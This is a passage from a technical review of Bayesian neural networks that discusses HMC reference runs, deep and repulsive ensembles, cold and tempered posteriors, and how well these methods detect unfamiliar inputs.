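Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on all their training data, using 512 TPUs (Google's processors for machine learning), to produce a reference for judging samplers that need less computation but have errors of unknown size. Their main network was a ResNet-20 that classified CIFAR-10 images. They replaced its batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch. They also replaced ReLU with smooth activation functions, which raised the acceptance rate. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images to divide the data evenly among the processors. They did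 not use data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because it leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning.

The prior variance of each weight was 1/5, so the recommended τ was 0.70. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour of computing. The first 50 samples from each of three chains were discarded and the next 240 kept, giving 720 networks. The whole run took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for one ordinary network.

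Even this run cannot prove that the chains reached the posterior. The usual convergence check, R-hat, compares the variance of all the chains' samples combined with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range, and much larger if they are stuck in different places. For three long chains, a value of 1.1 means the chains' averages differ by about a quarter of the spread within a chain.

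R-hat was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10, and for 98 per cent on the IMDB film reviews. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Part of the reason may be that the chains were exploring different copies of the same solution, which have different weights but give the same predictions.

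For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a single chain can reach many different functions without leaving a connected region of high posterior density. This agrees with the earlier discovery of low-loss paths between trained networks. However, R-hat cannot detect a region that none of the chains has visited. Sommer and Rügamer add that agreement between predictions can be a misleading test of convergence, and call for diagnostics designed for neural networks.

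### Comparison with cheaper methods

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so 0 means identical predictions. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
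|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 20 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single trained network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field inference | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 10,000 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 10,000 | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than single networks, deep ensembles, mean-field inference and SGLD on CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and IMDB. This is good evidence that a close approximation to the posterior can predict very well on data similar to the training data, at least without data augmentation. Leaving out augmentation probably hurts ordinary training most, since practitioners normally rely on it for images. HMC did not keep its advantage on corrupted images.

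On CIFAR-10, HMC was less well calibrated than deep ensembles and mean-field inference. Its predicted probabilities tended to be lower than the share of its predictions that were correct. Only the single network was clearly overconfident.

The cyclical sampler matched the accuracy of HMC with about 1/2,000 of the computation per chain, but its probabilities differed from HMC's by more than the HMC chains differed from one another. Good test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well. Mean-field inference was further from HMC than the deep ensemble was, even though, of the two, only mean-field inference is designed to approximate the posterior.

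### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

In a deep ensemble, each network starts from different random weights. Deep ensembles became popular after a 2017 paper by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and many researchers describe them as an alternative to Bayesian inference.

In 2020 Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that deep ensembles are a good form of Bayesian averaging. They saw the aim as approximating the predictive integral, and held that this depends most on including different functions that fit the data. Separately trained networks provide such functions, while a Gaussian around one solution mostly adds slight variations of the same function. In the comparison with HMC, the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than mean-field predictions were, which supports their argument.

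Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, reach the opposite conclusion by considering what happens as the ensemble grows. They prove that a member's probability of ending at a given minimum of the loss equals the probability that its random starting weights lie in the surrounding basin, the set of points from which training leads to that minimum. The basin's posterior probability has no influence. Suppose two basins are equally wide, but the energy is lower by 3 in one of them. The posterior gives that basin a probability of about 95 per cent. If random starting weights are equally likely to fall in either basin, on average half of the members will end up in each, however large the ensemble is.

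The ensemble also does not capture the width of each basin. In the one-weight network, every member trained with weight decay ends at 0.64, so they all give the same prediction at every input, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.45. The theorem assumes that the minima are separate points, which is false for most networks. However, Wild and colleagues note that the result would still depend on the starting distribution if the minima were connected.

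By the same theory, a correct ensemble must include the prior in each member's loss and add Langevin noise of the right size at each training step. Each member is then a separate Langevin chain, and its final weights approach a draw from the posterior as training time goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero.

Wild and colleagues tested whether this matters on eight small regression data sets. Plain ensembles had the best log-likelihood on three, Langevin ensembles on three, and a version with added repulsion between members on two. Their explanation for the lack of a clear winner is that a handful of members cannot represent how a posterior's probability is divided among a huge number of peaks. In an artificial problem with 2,000 minima, 16 of the 20 members were each in a minimum that contained no other member. Noise moved each member around within its basin but almost never out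 of it, so all three methods gave nearly the same result.

The disagreement is mostly about what "Bayesian" should mean. One definition requires a procedure to approach the posterior given enough computation, which HMC does and a plain deep ensemble does not. Another requires predictions close to the posterior average with a realistic amount of computation. By that standard, the ensemble did better on CIFAR-10 than mean-field inference, which is Bayesian by design. However, the spread of an ensemble has no guaranteed relation to the posterior spread, and the one-weight example shows that it can be zero when the correct spread is large.

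### Repulsive ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, make the members interact instead of adding noise. Their method starts from the KL divergence between the distribution of the members, ρ, and the posterior. The divergence falls fastest if each member moves in the direction

∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log ρ(w)

The first term pulls members towards high posterior density, and the second pushes them away from places where many other members already are. With a finite number of members, the program estimates ρ by placing a smooth bump k on each of them, which gives the update

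w_i ← w_i + ε ( ∇ log p(w_i | D) − Σ_j ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j) )

A common choice is k(w_i, w_j) = exp(−|w_i − w_j|²/h), where h sets the width of the bumps. In the one-weight network with two members and h = 0.2, the members settle at 0.41 and 0.87, where the pull and the push balance. Their standard deviation is 0.23, which is about half the correct value but closer to it than the zero a plain ensemble gives. If h is 0.4 or more, the repulsion is too weak near the peak and both members end at 0.64. The method converges to the posterior only as the number of members goes to infinity and the estimate of ρ becomes exact, so the claim in the paper's title does not strictly hold for an ensemble of ten.

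Repulsion between weights can also fail to make the networks' predictions differ, because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried repulsion between the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a regression task with two clusters of data, this version's predictions were uncertain between the clusters and closely resembled those of HMC, while plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights gave overconfident predictions there.

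The gains on images were small. With a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the best version with repulsion between weights raised accuracy from 85.6 to 85.9 per cent and barely changed the log-likelihood. The versions that compared outputs lowered accuracy to about 84.8 per cent, although their members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. These results fit the finding by Laurent and colleagues that separately trained image classifiers already compute different functions. Researchers still use the method to spread an ensemble over more of the loss landscape. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, uses it to separate real astronomical detections from false ones.

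### Sampling from trained networks

Ensembles and samplers can also be combined by training several networks separately, starting a stochastic-gradient or other sampler from each, and averaging all the resulting predictions. The ensemble covers different regions of weight space, and the samplers add the spread within each region.

Sommer and Rügamer argue that this has made sampling practical. They report that once training has found a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training did, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. The whole process therefore takes roughly twice as long as training the ensemble alone. The table shows three of the results they collected. Stochastic weight averaging, the baseline in the last row, averages the weights that one network passes through late in training.

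| Network and task | Weights | Baseline | Log-likelihood, baseline | Log-likelihood, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Stochastic weight averaging | −0.56 | −0.31 |

For the ResNet-18, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct class rises from 0.74 to 0.77, and accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent. The gain for the 73-million-weight network is larger, but it is measured against a single averaged network, which is an easier baseline than an ensemble.

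The ResNet-18 and transformer results come from Sommer and colleagues' constant-speed sampler, but they may not depend on that particular sampler. On the ResNet-18, an older cyclical version of SGLD had a log-likelihood of −0.258, compared with −0.260 for the new method. The new sampler's main practical advantage is probably that it needs less tuning. When Sommer and colleagues trained a small language model with badly chosen step sizes, stochastic-gradient HMC failed, while the new sampler still improved on the ensemble.

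Sampling requires computation beyond training, so a fair comparison should give the plain ensemble more members. Sommer and Rügamer made this comparison on a small regression task about aerofoil noise. The ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain, and it took longer to run.

These chains correct the spread within each basin, but they still have part of the problem that Wild and colleagues identified in ensembles. Short chains in a large network usually stay near their starting points, so the share of chains in each basin depends on training rather than on the posterior. In the example with two basins, half of the chains would still sample the basin with only 5 per cent of the posterior probability.

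### The cost of prediction and other objections

Prediction is now the larger computational burden, because every retained sample is a complete network that must process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one network, even if ten processor cores share the work. Storage also grows with the number of samples. A thousand copies of a network with 73 million weights take about 290 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per weight.

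Users often keep only every tenth or hundredth sample, but Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing nearly all of them and then compressing them into a smaller set that suits the task. An average prediction needs far fewer samples than an accurate estimate of a rare event. Methods for this compression are at an early stage. Until they improve, the claim that sampling takes about as much compute as training leaves out much of what is needed, because the samples must also be stored and used for prediction.

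Sommer and Rügamer also answer several objections to sampling, including that nobody can tell whether a sampler has reached the posterior. They concede this point, and say that sampling remains an approximate method but that its flexibility gives better predictions in many cases. They thereby give up much of the traditional argument for sampling, that it is exact in the long run, and argue from performance instead, as supporters of deep ensembles do.

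They argue that better predictions justify sampling if it needs a similar amount of computation, even if variational and Laplace methods will always scale at least as well. They also discount proofs that some of these simpler methods recover the posterior mean or correlations, because the proofs rely on assumptions that rarely hold for a posterior with many peaks. They agree that the simpler methods fit more easily into ordinary practice, which they attribute to a lack of good software for sampling. They answer concerns about storage by saying that any organisation able to train one of the largest language models can also afford to store many copies of it.

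Arnstad and colleagues are less optimistic, and say that samplers that are exact in the long run still take too much computation to be practical. This is compatible with the fast results above, which come from samplers that give up exactness. Arnstad and colleagues study a different sampler, the ZigZag, in which every weight moves at constant speed and reverses direction at random times. A weight moving uphill in energy reverses at a rate equal to the slope, while one moving downhill keeps going. In their version, a weight that reaches zero can also stay there for a random time, so the sampler can switch off connections completely.

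Simulating the reversal times requires an upper limit on the reversal rate over the next short interval. For a neural network, the program can only estimate this limit, and it checks the estimate only when it proposes a reversal. The ZigZag is therefore exact only if the reversal rate never exceeds the estimated limit between checks.

### Unstable rankings

Comparisons between methods can be unreliable, especially with little data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on 50 random subsets of each of five regression data sets, with 30 to 500 examples per subset. They scored the predictions by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the observed value. They used a statistical model to estimate the probability that one method has a better average score than another.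 The table gives this probability for Monte Carlo dropout against a deep ensemble. Cells are blank where the data set was too small.

| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | |
| 500 | 1.00 | | 0.95 | 1.00 | |

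With 50 examples, dropout is almost certainly better on the synthetic data, and the ensemble is almost certainly better on Yacht. On Energy, the better method changes between 100 and 200 examples. These differences between data sets and training sizes are mostly real, so repeating an experiment on one data set would not reveal them.

Even a well-established difference in averages may not show up in a single experiment. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, the probability that dropout is better on average is nearly 1, but dropout would do better in only 72 per cent of new pairs of training runs.

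The study weakens any general conclusion from the aerofoil comparison, which used one small data set and three random seeds. It does not directly test the claims made for sampling, because none of its six methods was an MCMC sampler and its networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

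## Whether the exact posterior predicts best

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that their networks predicted better when they deliberately used a distribution narrower than the exact posterior. This result conflicts with what researchers working on samplers and Gaussian approximations usually assume, which is that predictions improve as the approximation gets closer to the posterior.

### When the posterior is optimal

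Suppose we draw a weight vector w from the prior, then draw the training outputs and one new output y from the likelihood with those weights. Given the data, y follows the predictive distribution p(y | x, D). Predicting with another distribution q lowers the expected log score by KL(p(y | x, D) ‖ q), which is never negative. So no MAP estimate, ensemble or altered posterior can have a higher expected log score than the exact posterior average.

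This argument holds only if the prior and likelihood are right and the average is exact. Even then, the posterior predicts best only on average over all the functions and data sets that the prior and likelihood generate, so another prediction can do better in a particular case. In the one-weight network with a single observation, plugging in 0.64 beats averaging if the true weight is 0.64, but the forecaster can't know that it is. Averaged over all the weights that could have produced the observation, the plug-in prediction at x = 10 scores worse by about 38.

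### Cold and tempered posteriors

A cold posterior divides the energy U(w) by a temperature T below 1:

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T) = ( p(D | w) · p(w) )^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1 each example counts as much as ten copies of it would, and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks to a tenth. As T approaches zero, all the probability concentrates at the MAP estimate.

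A tempered posterior applies the temperature only to the likelihood, giving p(D | w)^(1/T) · p(w), although many papers use "tempered" and "cold" interchangeably. Variational methods usually target a tempered posterior. Wenzel and colleagues show that multiplying the KL term of the ELBO by λ is equivalent to targeting a posterior tempered with T = λ. Harvey and colleagues also temper the posterior by multiplying the likelihood term of their objective by k/n.

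In the one-weight network, cooling to T = 0.1 leaves the mean at 0.64 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.14. Tempering to 0.1 moves the mean to 0.78, because it strengthens the influence of the data but not of the prior. With Gaussian priors, cooling and tempering differ only in the width of the prior. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that a cold posterior with prior variance s² is identical to a tempered one with prior variance Ts².

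### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues used a stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum to sample from the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB film reviews. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly once the temperature T fell below 0.1, and they remained better than at T = 1 down to T = 0.0001. The average of 27 sampled networks predicted worse than one ordinarily trained network at T = 1 but better at T = 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Calibration improved at low temperatures on both tasks.

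Other researchers had already cooled their posteriors, often without emphasising it. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier samplers that used temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1,000, in one case because of a programming mistake, and variational papers that used λ between 1/2 and 1/100,000. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that predicted well at T = 1.

The IMDB comparison somewhat favours ordinary training. That network began to overfit after about ten passes through the data, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test result from any pass. Choosing that pass requires the test labels, which wouldn't be available in practice. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't have this problem.

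### Checks on the sampler and the prior

An inaccurate sampler could produce the same pattern, so Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs in several ways. In a correct simulation, the momentum of each weight follows a Gaussian of known variance. The observed momenta matched this distribution once the team rescaled each layer and reduced the step size towards the end of each cycle. The match shows that the simulated motion is accurate, but the chain may still have missed important regions.

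They also built a problem that meets the theorem's conditions by drawing a small network from the prior and using it to label 100 random inputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the sampler that needs less computation both predicted best at T = 1, as the theorem implies. Their results agreed closely, so the latter sampler is accurate on networks with ten units per layer.

Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on the real tasks. By extrapolating from ensembles of different sizes, Wenzel and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many samples at T = 1 would reach a log-likelihood of −0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than a cold posterior. Sampling also did not seem to cause the effect by destroying the good starting point that ordinary training relies on. When they resumed ordinary training from a sampled network, it recovered its usual accuracy.

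That left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. They suspected the prior because the effect grew with depth and width in fully connected networks, and because they had found that the ResNet's prior favours classifiers that hardly distinguish one photograph from another. But the effect persisted at every variance they tried for the Gaussian prior.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues disputed the cold posterior effect. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on IMDB, they tested six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. The exact posterior (T = 1) gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, and cooling slightly improved only calibration. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampling code on IMDB with its default settings and got an accuracy of 0.855 at T = 1, compared with the 0.81 originally reported. The original IMDB result may therefore have been due to the sampler's settings.

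The same code did reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues traced it to data augmentation, the random flips and shifts applied to training images. The table shows a ResNet-20 with and without augmentation, and with two kinds of normalisation layer.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-likelihood, T = 1 | Log-likelihood, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
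| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

With augmentation, cooling raises accuracy by about four percentage points. Without it, cooling does harm.

Augmentation matters because it turns the likelihood into something that is no longer a probability. Training averages the log probability of the label over the altered versions of an image, whereas a proper likelihood would average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat but only 0.1 for its mirror image. The proper average is 0.5 each for "cat" and "not cat". Averaging the logarithms amounts to using 0.3 for each, so the two add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

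Averaging the logarithms also counts all the versions together as one observation. Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues argue in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) that augmentation therefore makes the model too unsure of the labels, and that cooling corrects this. The right amount of cooling is harder to determine. If ten versions of an image were independent observations, the averaged log-likelihood should be multiplied by ten, which means T = 0.1. But a photograph and its mirror image are not independent, so the right value lies between 0.1 and 1.

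Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, constructed several models that include augmentation in a valid likelihood. The effect persisted, which suggests that the faulty likelihood is not the whole explanation. A trace of the effect also appears without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues ran a ResNet-20 with neither augmentation nor batch normalisation, and its accuracy was 87.8 per cent at T = 0.019 and 87.1 per cent at T = 1. That gap is about three standard errors, but the log-likelihoods were practically equal.

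Leaving out augmentation to make T = 1 optimal also lowers accuracy. The best accuracy in the table comes from combining augmentation with cooling. The ordinary network of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2 per cent with augmentation, while the long HMC run reached 89.6 per cent without it, though on fewer training images.

### Labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes

In regression, the noise level σ sets how strongly the observations affect the posterior. Tempering a Gaussian likelihood with T < 1 replaces σ² with Tσ² in the posterior, which is equivalent to assuming less noise. The softmax likelihood has no such parameter. Tempering with T = 0.5 squares the class probabilities, and the squares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 add up to 0.51, so they are not a probability distribution.

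Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov claimed that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a modified likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that the missing normalising factor depends on the weights, so one can't ignore it. They also reject assigning the missing 0.49 of probability to an extra outcome as "entirely non-Bayesian", because the modeller knows that the outcome never happens.

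Aitchison found a meaning for the extra outcome. The people who assembled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous pictures. Suppose that S labellers classify each image independently, and that the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If each labeller chooses class c with probability p_c, the image enters with label c with probability

p_c × p_c × … × p_c = p_c^S

This is the likelihood tempered with T = 1/S. With two labellers and the probabilities above, the labellers agree with probability 0.51, and the image is thrown away with probability 0.49.

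The match isn't perfect. The full likelihood includes the discarded images, which nobody kept. Predictions for test images that passed the same filter should also use renormalised probabilities, but people who use cold posteriors predict with the original ones. In Aitchison's simulations, the best temperature fell as S rose but only roughly followed 1/S.

Aitchison then tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. One network trained on 2,500 of the images that volunteers agreed on most, and another on 2,500 chosen at random. As the temperature fell, test error and log-likelihood changed by a factor of about three for the first network and by only about 20 per cent for the second. In another experiment, replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones weakened the effect, and with enough random labels, T near 1 worked better.

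A third test used about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cooling helped much less when the network trained on all the labels than when it trained on one per image. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times as strong, which would reduce the need for cooling whatever the reason the posterior was too wide. Aitchison acknowledges that using all the labels is similar to cooling, but replies that a Bayesian has to use them all.

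In the table above, cooling lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, although the dataset was just as curated. This is the main evidence against the idea that curation alone is enough to make cooling help. The Galaxy Zoo networks also trained on randomly rotated images, so that experiment doesn't separate the effect of curation from that of augmentation. The two may well work together, since a softened likelihood probably does most harm when the labels are nearly perfect. Ben Adlam, Jasper Snoek and Samuel Smith similarly suggested in 2020 that Bayesian networks overestimate the noise in the labels, partly because benchmark labels are so good.

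### Whether a better prior removes the effect

The evidence from priors on weights is mixed. Fortuin and colleagues' heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect, as Arbel and colleagues note in their review. But the correlated prior that Fortuin and colleagues used for convolutional networks had a clear advantage only with a cooled posterior, so it didn't remove the need for cooling.

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, put the belief in clean labels directly into the prior. A wider Gaussian can't express it. In their ResNet-20, widening the prior made networks drawn from the prior very confident, but the posterior at T = 1 remained unsure about the training images at every width. They therefore added a term that depends on the predictions:

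log p(w) = −Σ_j w_j² / 2s² + (α − 1) Σ_i Σ_k max( log p_k(x_i), v ) + constant

Here p_k(x_i) is the probability the network gives to class k for training image i. When α is below 1, the term rewards very small probabilities for some classes. Without the floor v (−10 or −50), this reward would grow without limit as the weights grew, and the posterior would not exist.

With augmentation and T = 1, lowering α from 1 raised training accuracy from 88 to 99 per cent and test accuracy from 89 to almost 94 per cent, close to the result of a cold posterior, so cooling isn't strictly necessary. But sampling from random starting weights failed completely for α below 0.8, because the prior favours confidence in a wrong class as much as in the right one. The sampler had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly. It also took about 200 samples to match the log-likelihood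 that the cold posterior reached with 20, since single samples sometimes gave the correct class a log probability of −50.

A second prior comes closer to a cold posterior in form. It multiplies the Gaussian by (max_k p_k)^(1/T − 1) for every training image. If the most probable class is the correct one, multiplying this factor by the ordinary likelihood p gives p^(1/T), exactly as in tempering. At T = 0.1, an image with a top probability of 0.5 reduces the prior density to 0.2 per cent of its value at complete confidence. Marek and colleagues could not sample from the resulting posterior because it has too many local peaks, but they conclude that a cold posterior approximates it. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, namely that tempered posteriors are exact posteriors for a different combination of prior and likelihood.

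These results give cooling a formal justification. They are less convincing as an account of belief, because the prior depends on which images are in the training set, and people normally choose T or α based on performance on held-out data.

### Whether the approximation is at fault

Most users never sample from the posterior, and their approximations can create a need for cooling even when the exact posterior has none. Odgers and colleagues show this for mean-field inference in linear regression. In the earlier example with two weights, the mean-field variance at (1, 1) was almost twice the exact one, and T = 0.52 makes the two variances equal. With 1,024 weights, equalizing them takes T = 0.05. Odgers and colleagues prefer cooling to tempering because cooling leaves the mean prediction unchanged.

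But one temperature can't correct the variance everywhere. At (1, −1), where there are no data, the mean-field variance was already far too small, and lowering the temperature to 0.52 nearly halves it.

Cheng and colleagues compared the influence of the approximation and the prior. They combined four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with seven approximations and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, although they used the Laplace approximation only with the priors its software supported. They tested the combinations on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, all without augmentation.

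For any one method, the accuracy curves for the different priors nearly coincided, but the curves differed far more between methods. Cooling greatly improved both mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, and gave mixed results for the Laplace approximation. Temperature had almost no effect on ensembles with repulsion between weights and a slight effect on those with repulsion between outputs. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method first, then tune the temperature, and work on simple priors last.

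That is sensible advice for users of these methods, but, as Cheng and colleagues say, it doesn't show that priors are unimportant. They fixed the scale of each prior and did not test priors designed to produce particular functions. The experiment also doesn't show how the exact posterior behaves. A small repulsive ensemble may respond weakly to temperature because its members are already close to peaks of the posterior at T = 1, so cooling changes little.

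Stochastic-gradient samplers can also produce samples that are more spread out than the posterior. In the earlier example with minibatches of ten, a temperature of about 0.46 would offset the excess spread. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that this excess contributed to the original results. It probably wasn't the main cause on CIFAR-10, where the effect persisted at every batch size tested.

### What the explanations leave open

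Augmentation, curated labels, an unsuitable prior and an overly wide approximation can each make the posterior at T = 1 fit the training data too loosely. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits in this way. Marek and colleagues likewise found that training accuracy almost perfectly predicted test accuracy across their methods. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) that they could reproduce the effect with augmentation, curation or the prior alone, so it probably has no single cause.

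However, knowing that a network underfits doesn't identify the cause. Augmentation explains the large effect on CIFAR-10, but not why the effect persisted in the models of Nabarro and colleagues. Curation explains why clean labels make cooling more useful, but not why cooling worsens predictions on the same clean images without augmentation. Approximation error explains the mean-field results, but not better predictions at T below 1 with an accurate sampler. Running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) at several temperatures with a valid model of augmentation would help separate these causes. Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation with HMC to future work.

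The effect also occurs without curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is. It reports that lower temperatures were clearly associated with better play on a set of simple video games, averaged over 50 runs. This result is harder to interpret because the program's choices determine which data it collects, and a narrower posterior changes those choices as well as the predictions.

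The theorem does not cover test inputs from a different source than the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues added random noise to handwritten test digits, HMC at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than an ordinarily trained network. At T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as the ordinary network, although temperature had made almost no difference on the clean digits.

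## Inputs unlike the training data

A program that reads handwritten digits may receive a photograph of a shoe, or a digit with dirt across it. It should flag the shoe as unfamiliar, because no digit is the right answer, but it should still read the dirty digit correctly, because the digit is legible. Bayesian averaging has done better at flagging unfamiliar images than at reading damaged but legible ones.

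### Confidence far from the data

Ordinary ReLU classifiers are often extremely confident about inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) traces this to the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, and from there the outputs change at a constant rate. The gap between the classes' outputs then almost always grows without limit, and softmax pushes the probability of one class towards 1. If the gap between two classes is 2δ at distance δ, the probability of the favoured class is 0.88 at δ = 1 and within about two billionths of 1 at δ = 10. Dividing all outputs by a constant greater than 1 doesn't prevent this, because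 the network still reaches the same confidence at a greater distance.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights limits this confidence in two-class networks, even if the other layers stay fixed. Far from the data, the mean output and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to δ. The growth therefore cancels in the earlier approximation, which divides the mean by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the output variance. If the mean is 2δ, the probability levels off at 0.96 when the standard deviation is δ and at 0.69 when it is 4δ.

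The ceiling on confidence can be very close to 1, so "fixes" is too strong a word for this result. More data shrinks the standard deviation in the directions the data determines, and at a standard deviation of 0.1δ the ceiling is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. A wider prior lowers the ceiling, but as Kristiadi and colleagues point out, it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

### Detection scores

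To test detection, researchers give each image an uncertainty score and estimate the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and gave an image a higher uncertainty score when its highest class probability was lower. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, and from SVHN, a set of house numbers.

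| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN (specialised detector) | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis (specialised detector) | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC did slightly better than the ensemble on both sets. But on house numbers, which should be the easier case, it ranked about 12 per cent of pairs wrongly. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, ranked 1 per cent wrongly. Part of the gap may come from the choice of score, since familiar but ambiguous images also get a low class probability.

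### Why the posterior can be narrow away from the data

The posterior can be narrow even where there are no data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model with only two functions, which differ at every input. Enough data in one place identify the right function, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty anywhere. The nine-setting network behaves similarly, because repeated observations at x = 1 would also determine its output at x = 1,000.

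Real networks can compute far more functions, but the width of the posterior still depends on how the prior links the function's values at different inputs. For a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, one observation with noise variance 0.25 reduces the variance of the function from 1 to 0.20 at the observed input and to 0.71 at distance 1, but hardly changes it at distance 3. The variance is therefore a good measure of unfamiliarity in this case. It is a poor measure for f(x) = wx with a standard normal prior on w and the same noise. After an observation at x = 1, the variance is 0.2x², which is 0.2 at the observed input but only 0.002 at x = 0.1, where there are no data.

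Infinitely wide ReLU networks have some of the same problems. Their prior variance differs from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no sign that their covariance depends on the distance between inputs as it does in the distance-based kernel. They computed the exact posterior of such a network for pairs of handwritten digits, treating the labels as numbers. The prediction for the most uncertain test digit was much more uncertain than the prediction for the least uncertain picture of clothing. On small problems, HMC with networks of moderate width gave a pattern of uncertainty similar to that of the infinite limit, so poor approximation is probably not the cause. Networks with cosine units gave a pattern much closer to that of the distance-based kernel.

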